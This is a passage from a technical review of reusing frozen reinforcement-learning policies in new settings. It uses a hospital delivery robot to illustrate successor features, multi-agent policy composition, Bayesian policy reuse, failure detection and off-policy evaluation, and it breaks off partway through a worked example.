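The experiments used a grid of three rows and four columns with one blocked cell. Two cells end the episode, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a penalty of 1, and every step carries a small penalty. The agent moves in its chosen direction with some probability and otherwise slips to one side. When slips are rare, the best policy takes the shortest path, even past the penalty cell. When slips are common, a longer route that keeps away from the penalty cell can be better.

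The agent trained in four versions of the grid, which combined a 65% or 95% chance of moving as intended with a step cost of 0.02 or 0.2. The test covered 620 combinations of the two settings. Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent chose the optimal action, and value error is the average difference from the optimal action values.

| Method | Policy accuracy | Value error |
|---|---|---|
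| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| The same, trained with varying slips only | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| The same, trained with varying step costs only | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Reward-only baseline, trained in all four versions | 86.7% | 0.131 |

The baseline, an earlier method called universal successor feature approximators, was trained on the same four versions of the grid but had no input for the dynamics. Its values were most accurate when the chance of moving as intended was slightly below 80%, close to the average of the 65% and 95% used in training. A hospital could get the same effect by pooling logs from dry and polished floors without recording which floor each log came from. The resulting values would fit a floor somewhere in between, which the robot might never drive on.

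The version trained only with varying slips had the least accurate values but the second-best policies. Value error alone is a poor predictor of how well a policy performs, because an agent can overestimate the value of every action in a state by the same amount and still choose the right one.

The results are encouraging for such a simple test, but 93.6% still means a wrong action in about one state out of sixteen, and the measure counts a mistake next to the penalty cell the same as one in a harmless corner. Nearly all the test settings also lay between the training settings. Most importantly, the agent received the true weights for both the reward and the dynamics, whereas in a new building somebody would have to measure the floors first. In a further experiment, the agent estimated the weights from a few interactions and adapted quickly, but reusing the policy this way requires trials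 in the new setting.

The method also depends on its linearity assumption. In the grid, the assumption holds exactly, because a change in slipperiness only changes how often each outcome occurs. It does not hold exactly for braking. On a floor halfway between the old one and the polished one, the robot would stop after about 1.33 metres every time, but an equal mixture of the two known patterns predicts that it stops after one metre half the time and after two metres otherwise. More patterns would improve the approximation. Any finite environment fits the assumption if every possible transition has its own feature, but a description that detailed would be very hard to learn. *Robust Successor Features* gives floors with varying friction as a suitable use, but acknowledges that linearity may fail in complex settings such as robot control.

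### Two robots that choose separately

A second robot can make stored values wrong even if the building stays the same. Suppose engineers train two robots together, and each library entry is a joint policy with one part per robot. For a new task, each robot could apply GPI to its own part of the library. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, point out that recent work on transferring policies to teams does this on the assumption that the single-agent guarantee carries over, and they prove that it doesn't.

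Each robot's stored values are based on the assumption that the other robot follows the same library entry. If the robots choose entries separately, they may choose different ones, and the assumption is then false for both.

In this example, robots A and B can each take the lift or the ramp. If they take different routes, each makes a delivery worth 6 points. If they take the same route, they block each other and neither delivers. Because the way to the lift is shorter, choosing it earns A 4 extra points or B 3, whatever happens afterwards. In the first library policy, A takes the lift and B the ramp, for a total of 16. In the second, A takes the ramp and B the lift, for a total of 15.

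| Robot and route | Value if the partner follows the first policy | Value if the partner follows the second policy | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lift | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| A, ramp | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, lift | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| B, ramp | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A and B each pick the lift because each expects the other to take the ramp. They block each other and earn 4 + 3 = 7, less than half of what either library policy would have earned. The values in the table are correct for the partner behavior used to calculate them, but neither agent behaves that way here.

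The counterexample by Zhao and Li has the same structure, with two agents, two steps and rewards that depend only on an agent's own action and the current state. When the agents choose separately, they earn a total of 268. The two library policies earn 287 and 213, and the best possible total is 321. One agent expected 134 and got 93, while the other's estimate was right, so a single outdated value was enough to cause the shortfall. The result is worse than only the better of the two library policies, although Zhao and Li describe it as worse than every policy in the library. The lift example shows that a result worse than every library policy is also possible.

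Central control avoids the problem in both cases. A controller that compares pairs of actions would calculate that both robots in the lift earn 7 and would send one up the ramp. But with five actions per robot, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have almost ten million, so central control is practical only for small teams.

### When separate choice is safe

Zhao and Li call a way of combining policies safe if the team never does worse than with the best policy in the library. Like the GPI theorem, this definition concerns return, not harm. They prove that separate choice is safe if it meets two conditions:

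- **Value validity.** The stored values are still correct when the team follows the new combination.
- **Selection alignment.** If each agent picks the action that is best for itself, the actions together are the best joint action.

The lift example violates value validity. It would violate selection alignment too if the lift were worth 4 extra points to both robots. The two plans would then be equally good, and even with correct values, each robot could pick its part of a different plan.

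Value validity holds automatically if no agent's movements or rewards depend on what the others do. This condition would hold for two robots in separate wings, but not if they shared a lift.

Zhao and Li prove that supermodularity is sufficient for selection alignment if the agents break ties in the same way. Supermodularity roughly means that the benefit of one agent switching to a better action is at least as large when the others have also switched. If differences in value are linear in the features, engineers can check for supermodularity with a short calculation from the library and the new weights, without running the robots. The proof covers only cases where the team's value is the sum of the agents' separate values.

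Synchronised composition instead switches the whole team at once. In each state, it picks the joint policy with the highest total value, and every agent follows its part of that policy. The lift robots would both follow the first policy and earn 16. Zhao and Li prove that this method is never worse than the best library policy, whatever the dynamics, as long as the stored values are correct for the new task.

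Synchronised composition is less flexible, though. With three joint policies, a team of two can behave in only three ways in any state, whereas it would have nine combinations if each agent chose separately. The library may have no joint policy in which one robot rushes blood samples to the laboratory while the other delivers post without hurry.

### How large the effect was in experiments

Zhao and Li tested both methods with two agents on a 5×5 grid. The agents have a library of four joint policies and collect rewards near certain cells for 40 steps. In one set of tasks, both agents have the same best area. When they aim for the same cell, they collide with a probability the experimenters set. A collision blocks one of them and carries a 2-point penalty.

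| Chance of a collision at a shared cell | Return, separate choice | Return, whole team switches | Collision rate, separate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.77 | 31.52 | 0% |
| 25% | 29.96 | 31.36 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 21.04 | 31.27 | 22.5% |
| 75% | 13.67 | 31.15 | 31.8% |
| 100% | 7.07 | 31.24 | 36.9% |

Separate choice was clearly better without collisions, but it had already fallen behind when the chance of collision was 25%. It did even worse with larger teams. With five agents and collisions guaranteed, it returned −37.00, compared with 47.29 for switching the whole team. In tasks where the two agents had separate areas, they never collided, and separate choice returned about 38 at every setting, while switching the whole team returned about 23.

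The collapse has two causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The stored values relied on outdated assumptions about the partner, and they omitted the collision penalty because Zhao and Li deliberately left it out of the features. The theoretical counterexample has no missing feature, so outdated values can cause a loss on their own, but that loss could be smaller than the one in the table.

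The missing feature also made the supposedly safe method fail. When Zhao and Li added a joint policy that sends both agents to the contested area, the return of the whole-team switch dropped from 31.24 to 7.08 in the setting where collisions were certain. The library still contained the policies worth 31.24, but the new policy had a higher value because that value left out collisions. With no collisions, adding the same policy raised the return from 31.52 to 38.72. A hospital that tests an enlarged library only in quiet corridors would therefore see the improvement but not the loss that collisions cause.

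To get both safety and flexibility, Zhao and Li train an additional network that picks a library policy for each agent. Its choices depend on the other agents' tasks, and it is trained on the full reward, including collisions. It returned 31.18 when collisions were certain and 38.44 when there were none, nearly matching the better method in both cases. However, it doesn't have the same guarantee. At a 50% chance of collision, Zhao and Li report two returns for what appears to be the same setting, 30.94 and 28.34, both below the whole-team switch's 31.27. The network needs no training after deployment, but training it beforehand requires a realistic environment, which a hospital with only a fixed library may not have.

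### The traffic test

Zhao and Li also simulated traffic on a Manhattan street grid with 196 intersections, each controlled by its own agent. Cars queuing at one intersection can block the one before it, so the agents affect each other and value validity fails. In one task all the agents have the same goal, and in the other the weights given to queues, waiting time, pressure (a measure of congestion) and speed differ between agents.

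| Method | Return, same goal | Return, different goals | Average wait, same goal | Average wait, different goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choice | 2009 | 1515 | 10.35 s | 8.57 s |
| Whole team switches | 1993 | 1527 | 11.95 s | 8.50 s |
| Trained network | 2165 | 1650 | 6.60 s | 5.48 s |

Separate choice achieved a return within 1% of the whole-team switch in both tasks, and Zhao and Li make no claim about which is better. Violating a condition removes the guarantee, but the actual loss depends on how strongly the agents affect each other and how harmful a conflict is. A queue at a traffic light causes a delay of a few seconds, while two robots that meet at the top of the stairs could cause an injury.

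A larger library again did not help the whole-team switch. Its return on the shared goal was 2032 with one to three joint policies and 1993 with five. The trained network did best on both tasks, but it had trained for 200 episodes on the street network, so the comparison mostly shows the value of that practice.

### Agents that work against the robot

Some agents in the new setting may be opponents, such as a thief who wants the medicines the robot carries. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends GPI to games in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. Its agent assumes the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the action with the best worst case over both the opponent's replies and the library policies.

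Amatya and colleagues write that the resulting policy does no worse than any policy in the library. The inequality they state is weaker:

Q^Π(s, a, b) ≥ min_i Q^{Π_i}(s, a, b) − 2ε/(1 − γ),

where b is the opponent's action. The ordinary GPI theorem has a maximum where this one has a minimum. If one library policy would earn 10 against the thief and another −40, the inequality guarantees only −40, even with exact values. Adding a bad policy can therefore lower the guarantee.

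In the experiments, an evader tries to reach an exit on a 5×5 grid before a pursuer catches it. After each move of the exit, the transferred values were compared, before any new training, with those of a standard method trained for 2,000 episodes on the new task. The average difference was 0.07 when the exit moved by one cell, 0.14 when it moved by four and 0.62 when it moved by five. In the last case, the values were far off even though the grid and the rules had stayed the same. Assuming a perfect opponent is cautious against a thief, but it doesn't suit visitors, who are trying neither to help the robot nor to stop it.

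### What other studies of reuse have found

*Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Patil and Ghofrani, 2026) reviews 15 studies, selected from 589 records, that reused trained models in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). Positive results came mostly from cases where the old and new tasks shared much of their structure, or where the method had an explicit way to limit or adjust what it reused. When the tasks differed greatly and the method had no such mechanism, reuse could make performance worse.

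Patil and Ghofrani describe several of these mechanisms, which they call gating or alignment. A method by Zhang and colleagues restricts reuse according to how uncertain its model is. Du and colleagues weight the old knowledge so that less of it carries over when the transfer looks unsafe. Another method learns when to stop following an old policy. These are sensible precautions, but a robot that can't learn in the new building can't discover when to stop following its old policy there, so its engineers would have to set a rule in advance.

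The review is limited evidence for the hospital's case. A single reviewer selected and coded the studies, using two databases and the references in eligible papers. Twelve of the 15 studies concern transfer or distillation (training a new model to imitate an old one), and few compare reuse with a model trained from scratch using the same total compute. Patil and Ghofrani also left out methods that only combine outputs at inference, which probably excludes LEVER and GPI with a fixed library. LEVER reuses models trained for different rewards, but almost none of the studies do, and nearly all of them reuse models that differ in their data or tasks.

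The agents in the review could usually keep learning after the transfer, so they had a chance to recover from a bad start. A robot with a frozen policy would probably do worse under the same mismatch. Patil and Ghofrani propose a benchmark that keeps the new task fixed and varies how much it overlaps with the old tasks. If the benchmark included frozen policies, it could measure how much mismatch makes reusing them worse than training from scratch.

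## What is lost when a deployed agent gets no feedback?

An agent that starts with an unsuitable policy can often recover if it gets feedback on how well the policy is working. Earlier policy reuse methods depended on this feedback, so they show what a library loses without it.

### Bayesian policy reuse

Rosman and colleagues assume that the agent has already encountered several types of task. Before deployment, engineers run every library policy on every type and record the returns and signals. A signal is any observation that correlates with a policy's performance, such as the total return, the individual rewards or a record of which action led to which state.

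In a new task, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It picks a policy based on its belief, which is a probability for each known type of task.
2. It runs that policy for a whole episode and receives a signal.
3. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule,

b_t(τ) = P(σ_t | τ, π_t) b_{t−1}(τ) / Σ_{τ′} P(σ_t | τ′, π_t) b_{t−1}(τ′),

where τ is a type of task, π_t the policy it ran and σ_t the signal it received.

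The first example is a robot golfer that can't measure its distance from the hole. Its four clubs are the policies, and it has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. After each shot, it can tell only roughly how far the ball landed from the hole. The new hole is 179 yards away. The robot starts with a 3-wood, which hits the ball about 215 yards. The ball lands 35 yards too far, which the robot registers as "between 20 and 50 yards too far".

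The 3-wood's distances have a standard deviation of 8 yards, which is enough to work out the update approximately:

| Known hole | Belief before the shot | Chance of this signal | Belief after the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 yards | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 yards | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 170 yards | 25% | 73% | 96% |
| 220 yards | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The best club for the 170-yard hole is the 3-iron, which hits the ball about 180 yards. The robot's next shot with it lands 13 yards too far. The robot's belief that it is playing the 170-yard hole rises above 99%, and it keeps the 3-iron. The 3-iron is the right club for the new hole, and the robot found it after one bad shot.

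The robot is now almost certain which known hole is most similar, but the new hole isn't any of the four. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the robot can become just as certain when every known type is a poor match. A hospital robot that knows only carpet and dry lino could become confident that a polished floor is dry lino.

In a larger simulation based on the poacher problem, the drones had 68 locations to search, each with its own policy. Three of the six rules for choosing the next policy settled on one after about 15 episodes, about a quarter of the number needed to try every policy. Two others hadn't settled after 50. A hospital robot using the wrong policy could fall in its first episode, which is more serious than the time a drone loses by searching the wrong hill.

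Rosman and colleagues also compared kinds of signal in a simulated telephone service with 20 language models to choose from. The agent lost least when it received the full record of states and actions, and most when it received only the total return. A hospital robot collects a similar record on every trip, even if nobody scores its work, but in strict inference-time reuse it cannot use that record to change its policy.

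### Learning when to stop following a policy

Bayesian policy reuse changes policy only between episodes. Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Policy Reuse*, let the agent switch during an episode. For each stored policy, it learns the probability of stopping in each state,

β(s) = 1/(1 + e^{−θ(s)}),

which starts at one half because θ starts at 0. The agent then adjusts θ according to

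θ(s) ← θ(s) + αβ(s)(1 − β(s))(Q_best(s) − Q_current(s)),

where α is the learning rate, Q_current the value of following the current policy and Q_best the highest value of any option in that state.

Suppose the current policy is worth 2 near the stairs, another is worth 6, and α is 0.2. One update raises θ from 0 to 0.2 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.2, which raises the stopping probability from 50% to 55%. After many visits, this probability approaches 100%, so the agent stops using the policy there but may still use it elsewhere.

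Li and colleagues also fill gaps in the library by adding, for each basic action, a policy that takes that action in every state. In one navigation task, the agent followed stored policies out of a room, then used basic actions near the goal, where no stored policy helped. When the researchers fixed the stopping probability at one half instead of letting the agent learn it, the agent settled on a worse policy in both a grid world and a video game.

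All of this learning uses rewards from the new task. Without them, a hospital robot could still take any basic action, but it couldn't learn which ones were good. The proof that the method finds an optimal policy also assumes that the agent tries every option in every state infinitely often, which would include dangerous ones such as driving down the stairs.

### When the first choice is final

Without feedback, the robot golfer continues to assign a 25% probability to each known hole, and it has to pick one club and keep it. The best choice when all four holes are equally likely is the 6-iron, which hits the ball about 150 yards. On the new hole, the robot's shots would land about 29 yards short on average, however many it took. With the 3-iron, the average miss would be about 6 yards.

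A hospital might face the following choice. The engineers believe there is a 90% chance that the new floors are like the old ones and a 10% chance that they are slippery. A fast policy earns 10 points per shift on ordinary floors but loses 40 on slippery ones, while a careful policy earns 4 on either. The fast policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 per shift, so it looks slightly better. Over 100 shifts, the totals are:

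| Strategy | Ordinary floors | Slippery floors | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy throughout | 1,000 | −4,000 | 500 |
| Careful policy throughout | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Fast policy, replaced after one bad shift | 1,000 | 356 | 936 |

Feedback nearly doubles the value of starting with the fast policy because it limits the loss to one shift, though it doesn't prevent the harm done in that shift. If the robot can't change its policy, a careful first choice matters much more, especially if the hospital has a limit on falls.

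In the poacher simulation, either a larger library or more episodes reduced the losses. An agent without feedback gains nothing from more episodes, so its losses depend entirely on the library's contents and the first choice.

### How small mistakes add up

Even a well-chosen policy makes occasional mistakes, and one mistake can lead to others. Behaviour cloning is the classic case. Engineers train a network to predict what an expert did in recorded demonstrations, so the network learns only from situations the expert got into. If a mistake takes a robot half a metre off the expert's usual route, the robot may be in a position the demonstrations don't include, where its next action is more likely to be wrong.

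Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on this effect, which they credit to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. If the cloned policy π makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's situations, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost over T steps and π* is the expert. The bound contains T twice because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake, and each one can spoil up to T steps.

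With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100, which means that every step could go wrong. The actual number depends on what happens after a mistake:

| After a mistake | Expected bad steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The robot is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| The robot stays off course until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| The robot never gets back on course | 37 |

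The last figure follows from the robot's chance of still being on course after t steps, which is 0.99^t. Over 200 steps the figure is 114, so doubling the length of the route roughly triples the number of bad steps. The figure of 29 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen's work on predicting sequences. For short tasks or small error rates, both calculations give a number of bad steps that grows almost with the square of the task's length.

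Their remedy is a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it gets into with the correct action, and the engineers add these examples to the data and retrain. The learner then acts again, and the process repeats. If the resulting policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that it gets into itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always limit the damage to three steps, the extra cost in the example is at most 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3. DAgger also did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

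The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. No expert can undo a robot's fall down the stairs, and in such a case u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. To prevent irreversible harm, someone has to correct the robot before it acts.

Imitation errors don't always grow quadratically. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that they grow only linearly with the length of the task, without any corrections, under these conditions:

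- training maximises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's recorded actions (known as the log loss);
- the expert always takes the same action in the same state;
- one set of parameters serves for every time step;
- the network can represent the expert's policy exactly.

If the total reward is capped regardless of a task's length, the cloned policy's loss relative to the expert doesn't grow with length. Quadratic growth can return when the expert's actions are partly random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies' losses relative to the expert didn't increase as the tasks became longer.

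This makes compounding error less inevitable than the older bound suggests. But Foster and colleagues assume that the policy acts in the same environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so their guarantee does not extend to a policy reused in a new building. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have usually practised recovering from their own mistakes, which should help, but that practice also took place in the original building.

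### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

A network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour if it has a memory. Its input then includes what happened earlier, so it can act differently in the same corridor after different experiences.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should produce policies of this kind whenever the agent will go on interacting with its environment. They think such a policy must have memory, try uncertain actions, and correct itself when an action turns out badly. It doesn't necessarily need rewards, because ordinary observations may reveal how the environment works.

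The reasoning is similar to the golfer's. A fixed dataset D is compatible with many possible environments M, and each new experience makes some of them more likely than others:

Pr(M | D, h) ∝ Pr(M | D) Pr(h | M, D),

where h is the history since deployment. A network with memory can learn to approximate this update without ever writing down a belief. Ni and colleagues build on a 2021 argument by Ghosh and colleagues that even an agent with perfect sensors is in a partly hidden situation, because it doesn't know which of these environments it is in. The best policy may therefore take an action just to find out.

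For the hospital robot, such an action could be a braking test. In the example from the last section, going straight on was worth 10 on an ordinary floor and −50 on a polished one, while the long corridor was worth 7 on both. If the floor has a 4% chance of being polished, going straight on has an expected value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 50 = 7.6, which is higher than the corridor's 7. The best policy without memory therefore sends the robot straight on, and it falls if the floor is polished.

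A policy with memory could test the floor before choosing a route, by braking from 1 metre per second in the middle of an empty corridor. The robot would stop within 25 centimetres on the old floor but need 50 on the polished one. If the robot loses 0.2 points for the test and then picks the better route, the expected value is 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 7 − 0.2 = 9.68, and it doesn't fall on either floor.

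This test takes little effort, is harmless and is easy to interpret, but many aren't. A robot that drives up to an unfamiliar ledge to find out whether it is a step may fall. Offline methods usually keep to actions that their data covers. Ni and colleagues accept that some of this caution may still be necessary, and that it suits high-stakes settings. They also note that most tests of adaptability so far have used very simple choice problems or small modifications of a task, and that the theory is largely undeveloped. Their argument is a convincing reason to train policies differently, but there is little evidence yet that such policies would be safe in a new building.

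It also doesn't help with an existing library of memoryless policies, because engineers would have to train the ability in beforehand. LEVER's value tables depend only on the current state. Ni and colleagues point out that behavioural foundation models are static and memoryless once they have their task vector.

In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) let the agent change its weights during deployment, but only after it detects that its situation differs from the training data. A frozen policy can't update its weights, but engineers can still add the detector to it.

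### How a failure detector works

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector, FAIL-Detect. It needs records of successful runs only, so it suits an organisation that has logged few accidents.

The first part scores how unusual the robot's observations are. In the version Xu and colleagues favour, a model learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise that clusters around zero. An unfamiliar observation usually ends up far from zero, and its squared distance from zero is the score.

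The second part sets a threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, engineers record the highest score from each of 99 successful trips that they didn't use for training, then sort these scores from lowest to highest. If they accept false alarms on 5% of successful trips, they use the 95th score as the threshold. As long as conditions stay the same, a new successful trip has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. FAIL-Detect's threshold varies during the task because a score that is normal while a robot grips a towel may indicate a problem while it waits.

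Xu and colleagues tested the failure detector FAIL-Detect in simulation and on real robots. In one test, a robot trained to clean up spills with white and grey towels had to use a green one. In another, a robot had to fold a towel that was already crumpled, with a spatula lying next to it. The robots could still succeed in these conditions but usually failed. Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors.

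The threshold limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. A policy can fail in a situation that looks normal. For example, a polished floor may look just like the old one until the robot brakes. In the new building, even the limit on false alarms may not hold, because the threshold was set using successful trips in the old building.

Unfamiliar observations aren't always dangerous. New posters on a wall could set off an alarm even though the robot can drive past them safely. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage, in which a model that interprets images filters out harmless differences. That could reduce false alarms, but the model can also filter out a real danger.

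### Missed dangers and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more failures but also stops more trips that would have gone well. The following figures are invented, for 1,000 trips of which 20 are heading for a failure:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (90% of failures caught, 10% false alarms) | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| High (60% of failures caught, 2% false alarms) | 12 | 8 | About 20 |

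With the low threshold, only about one alarm in six is real. If a missed failure counts as 50 points of harm and a false alarm as 1, the low threshold is still better, with a total of 198 points against about 420. If each false alarm counts as 10 points because a nurse has to leave a patient, the high threshold is better, with about 600 points against 1,080. A hospital needs to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can sensibly choose a threshold.

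An alarm is also useless if it comes too late to act on. On the polished floor, the robot needs two metres to stop from full speed, so a correct alarm 1.5 metres from the stairs doesn't prevent the fall. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) evaluates detectors by their false alarms and by the average time they take to raise an alarm in failed runs. That average includes only the failures the detector caught, so a detector that misses half of all failures can still seem fast.

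Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set targets for both kinds of error. Their detector monitors vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It reads the network's internal signals and chooses a threshold that should satisfy

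P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses α, β and δ. An early detection is an alarm raised no later than when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck.

When conditions matched the calibration data, both targets held in every run for which the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57–71% of runs for other detectors. On tasks new to the detector, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the others. This is a clear improvement, but the method still missed this target in 14–60% of certified runs on new tasks, where a hospital would most want the guarantee.

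The detector also needs records of failures that show when each one began. Podolinsky and colleagues found that it worked better when they trained it on the moments before a failure than when they also included what came afterwards. Their dataset contains 3,180 labelled episodes. An organisation with only successful logs would have to cause failures in a simulator or on a test track first.

### What to do after an alarm

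A system that can't learn after deployment may still be able to adjust its policy's actions without changing the policy's weights. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated chemical reactor that produces heat as it makes plastic. A second network, trained on old data, estimates a penalty for each possible action. This estimate is convex in the action, so a few small steps of gradient descent from the policy's proposal lead towards an action with a lower estimated penalty, without getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

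Durkin and colleagues report that the combination stayed stable during reactor startup and product switches in either direction, and that it could outperform traditional controllers. But the second network, like the policy, depends on past data, so it may recommend a bad correction under conditions the data doesn't cover.

The system can also refuse the task or hand over to a fallback, a conservative action or controller. Refusing is easiest while the robot is still in its charging bay. Once the robot is moving, it needs a fallback that works from wherever it is, and there may not be one:

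- The robot is already too close to the stairs to stop.
- The robot can stop, but it would block an emergency exit during a fire.
- The robot is carrying urgent medicine and nobody is free to fetch it.
- The fallback controller assumes the braking distance of the old floor.

In the reactor, doing nothing could be dangerous too, because the reaction may keep producing heat. So engineers also have to test a fallback in the new conditions, and the alarm must come early enough for the fallback to work.

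Asking for help is a milder alternative to refusal. If a porter's visit loses the robot 2 points and a failure loses it 50, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failure is above 4%, provided the porter can prevent the failure. That chance is hard to know, because a detector's score isn't necessarily a probability.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy to make that decision. It learns from records of when past interventions helped and how well the robot was progressing on its own. They tested it in simulation and with real operators, and report fewer unnecessary alerts, more efficient exploration and better support for beginners, without making experts perform worse. The training requires records of people helping the robot, which a library of policies may not include.

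*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to the hospital's. Its benchmark tests whether an agent can decide when to act and when to hand control to an expert in an environment that has changed since training. The agent had no contact with the expert in training, so it has to judge its own limits without having seen how much the expert can help.

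Help is only useful if the robot can wait safely until help arrives. A robot that stops at an unfamiliar corner can wait two minutes for a porter, but one sliding towards the stairs can't. Even after the porter answers, the robot will have to ask again at the same corner on its next trip unless someone changes its map or rules.

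## Can logged data show how a reused policy will behave?

Alarms and porters can only help once the robot is moving, so the hospital would like to know beforehand how a policy will behave. It may have logs of trips made under a different policy β, called the behaviour policy. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses such logs to estimate the expected return J(π) of a candidate policy π. If the logs also record costs, the same formulas can estimate expected cost.

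### Reweighting recorded trips

Importance sampling gives each recorded trip a weight that depends on how likely the candidate would have been to make the same choices. Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, write the probability of a trip τ under the candidate as

p_π(τ) = p_β(τ) × π(a₀ | s₀)/β(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × …,

with one ratio for each step. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel and engineers don't need to know them. The product of the ratios is the trip's weight ρ. Averaging the weighted returns of n trips gives the per-trajectory estimate,

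Ĵ = (ρ₁G₁ + ρ₂G₂ + … + ρ_nG_n)/n.

A later action can't affect an earlier reward. Per-decision importance sampling therefore multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t ρ_{i,0:t} r_{i,t}.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of trips:

Ĵ = (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρ_nG_n)/(ρ₁ + … + ρ_n).

The per-trajectory and per-decision estimates are right on average but can be far off for a single log. The weighted estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns, which makes it more stable but biases it when few trips match.

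All of these formulas need the probabilities β(a | s), and a hospital may not have them. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* that logging them is often impossible, for example when the behaviour policy mixes machine learning with hard-coded business rules. Engineers can estimate the probabilities by training a network to imitate the logged actions, but the network's errors then affect every weight.

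The behaviour policy must also sometimes take every action the candidate might take. Library policies are often deterministic, so their logs contain only one action per state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which studies policies that rank items, reports that methods relying on randomness in the log are severely biased in this case.

### Estimating values

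Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) doesn't need those probabilities. It trains a network to estimate the candidate's action values from single recorded transitions, by repeatedly moving each value towards

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

FQE estimates the return as the network's value for the starting state. It can combine the beginning of one trip with the end of another, but this works only if the state describes everything that affects what happens next. The network must also be accurate for the candidate's actions, including rare ones, because errors spread to earlier states.

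A doubly robust estimate starts with values like these and uses the log to correct them. Working backwards from the end of each trip, it calculates

Ĵ_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t[r_t + γĴ_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)],

where ρ_t is the ratio for that step alone. The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the values predicted. Jiang and Li introduced this version for reinforcement learning in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). According to *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the estimate is good if either the model behind the values is accurate or the engineers know the behaviour policy. A hospital with poor values and guessed probabilities has neither protection.

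Marginalised methods compare how often the two policies would take an action in a given state, rather than how likely they are to make a whole trip:

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t w_t(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) r_{i,t}, where w_t = d_t^π(s, a)/d_t^β(s, a).

Here d_t is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t. Each reward gets a single ratio, so the weights don't multiply along the trip. But engineers must estimate the ratios, which is possible only if different trips pass through the same or similar states. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) found in simulated tests that other importance-sampling methods also improved greatly when they used such ratios.

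### Eight trips worked by hand

In this made-up log, the robot chose at random between the corridor and the lobby, then at random between a slow and a fast handover at the ward. The candidate always takes the corridor and hands over slowly. There is no discounting.

| Trip | Route (reward) | Handover (reward) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor (1) | Slow (6) | 7 |
| 2 | Corridor (1) | Slow (4) | 5 |
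| 3 | Corridor (1) | Slow (6) | 7 |
| 4 | Corridor (1) | Fast (2) | 3 |
| 5 | Lobby (3) | Slow (5) | 8 |
| 6 | Lobby (3) | Fast (1) | 4 |
| 7 | Lobby (3) | Slow (4) | 7 |
| 8 | Lobby (3) | Fast (3) | 6 |

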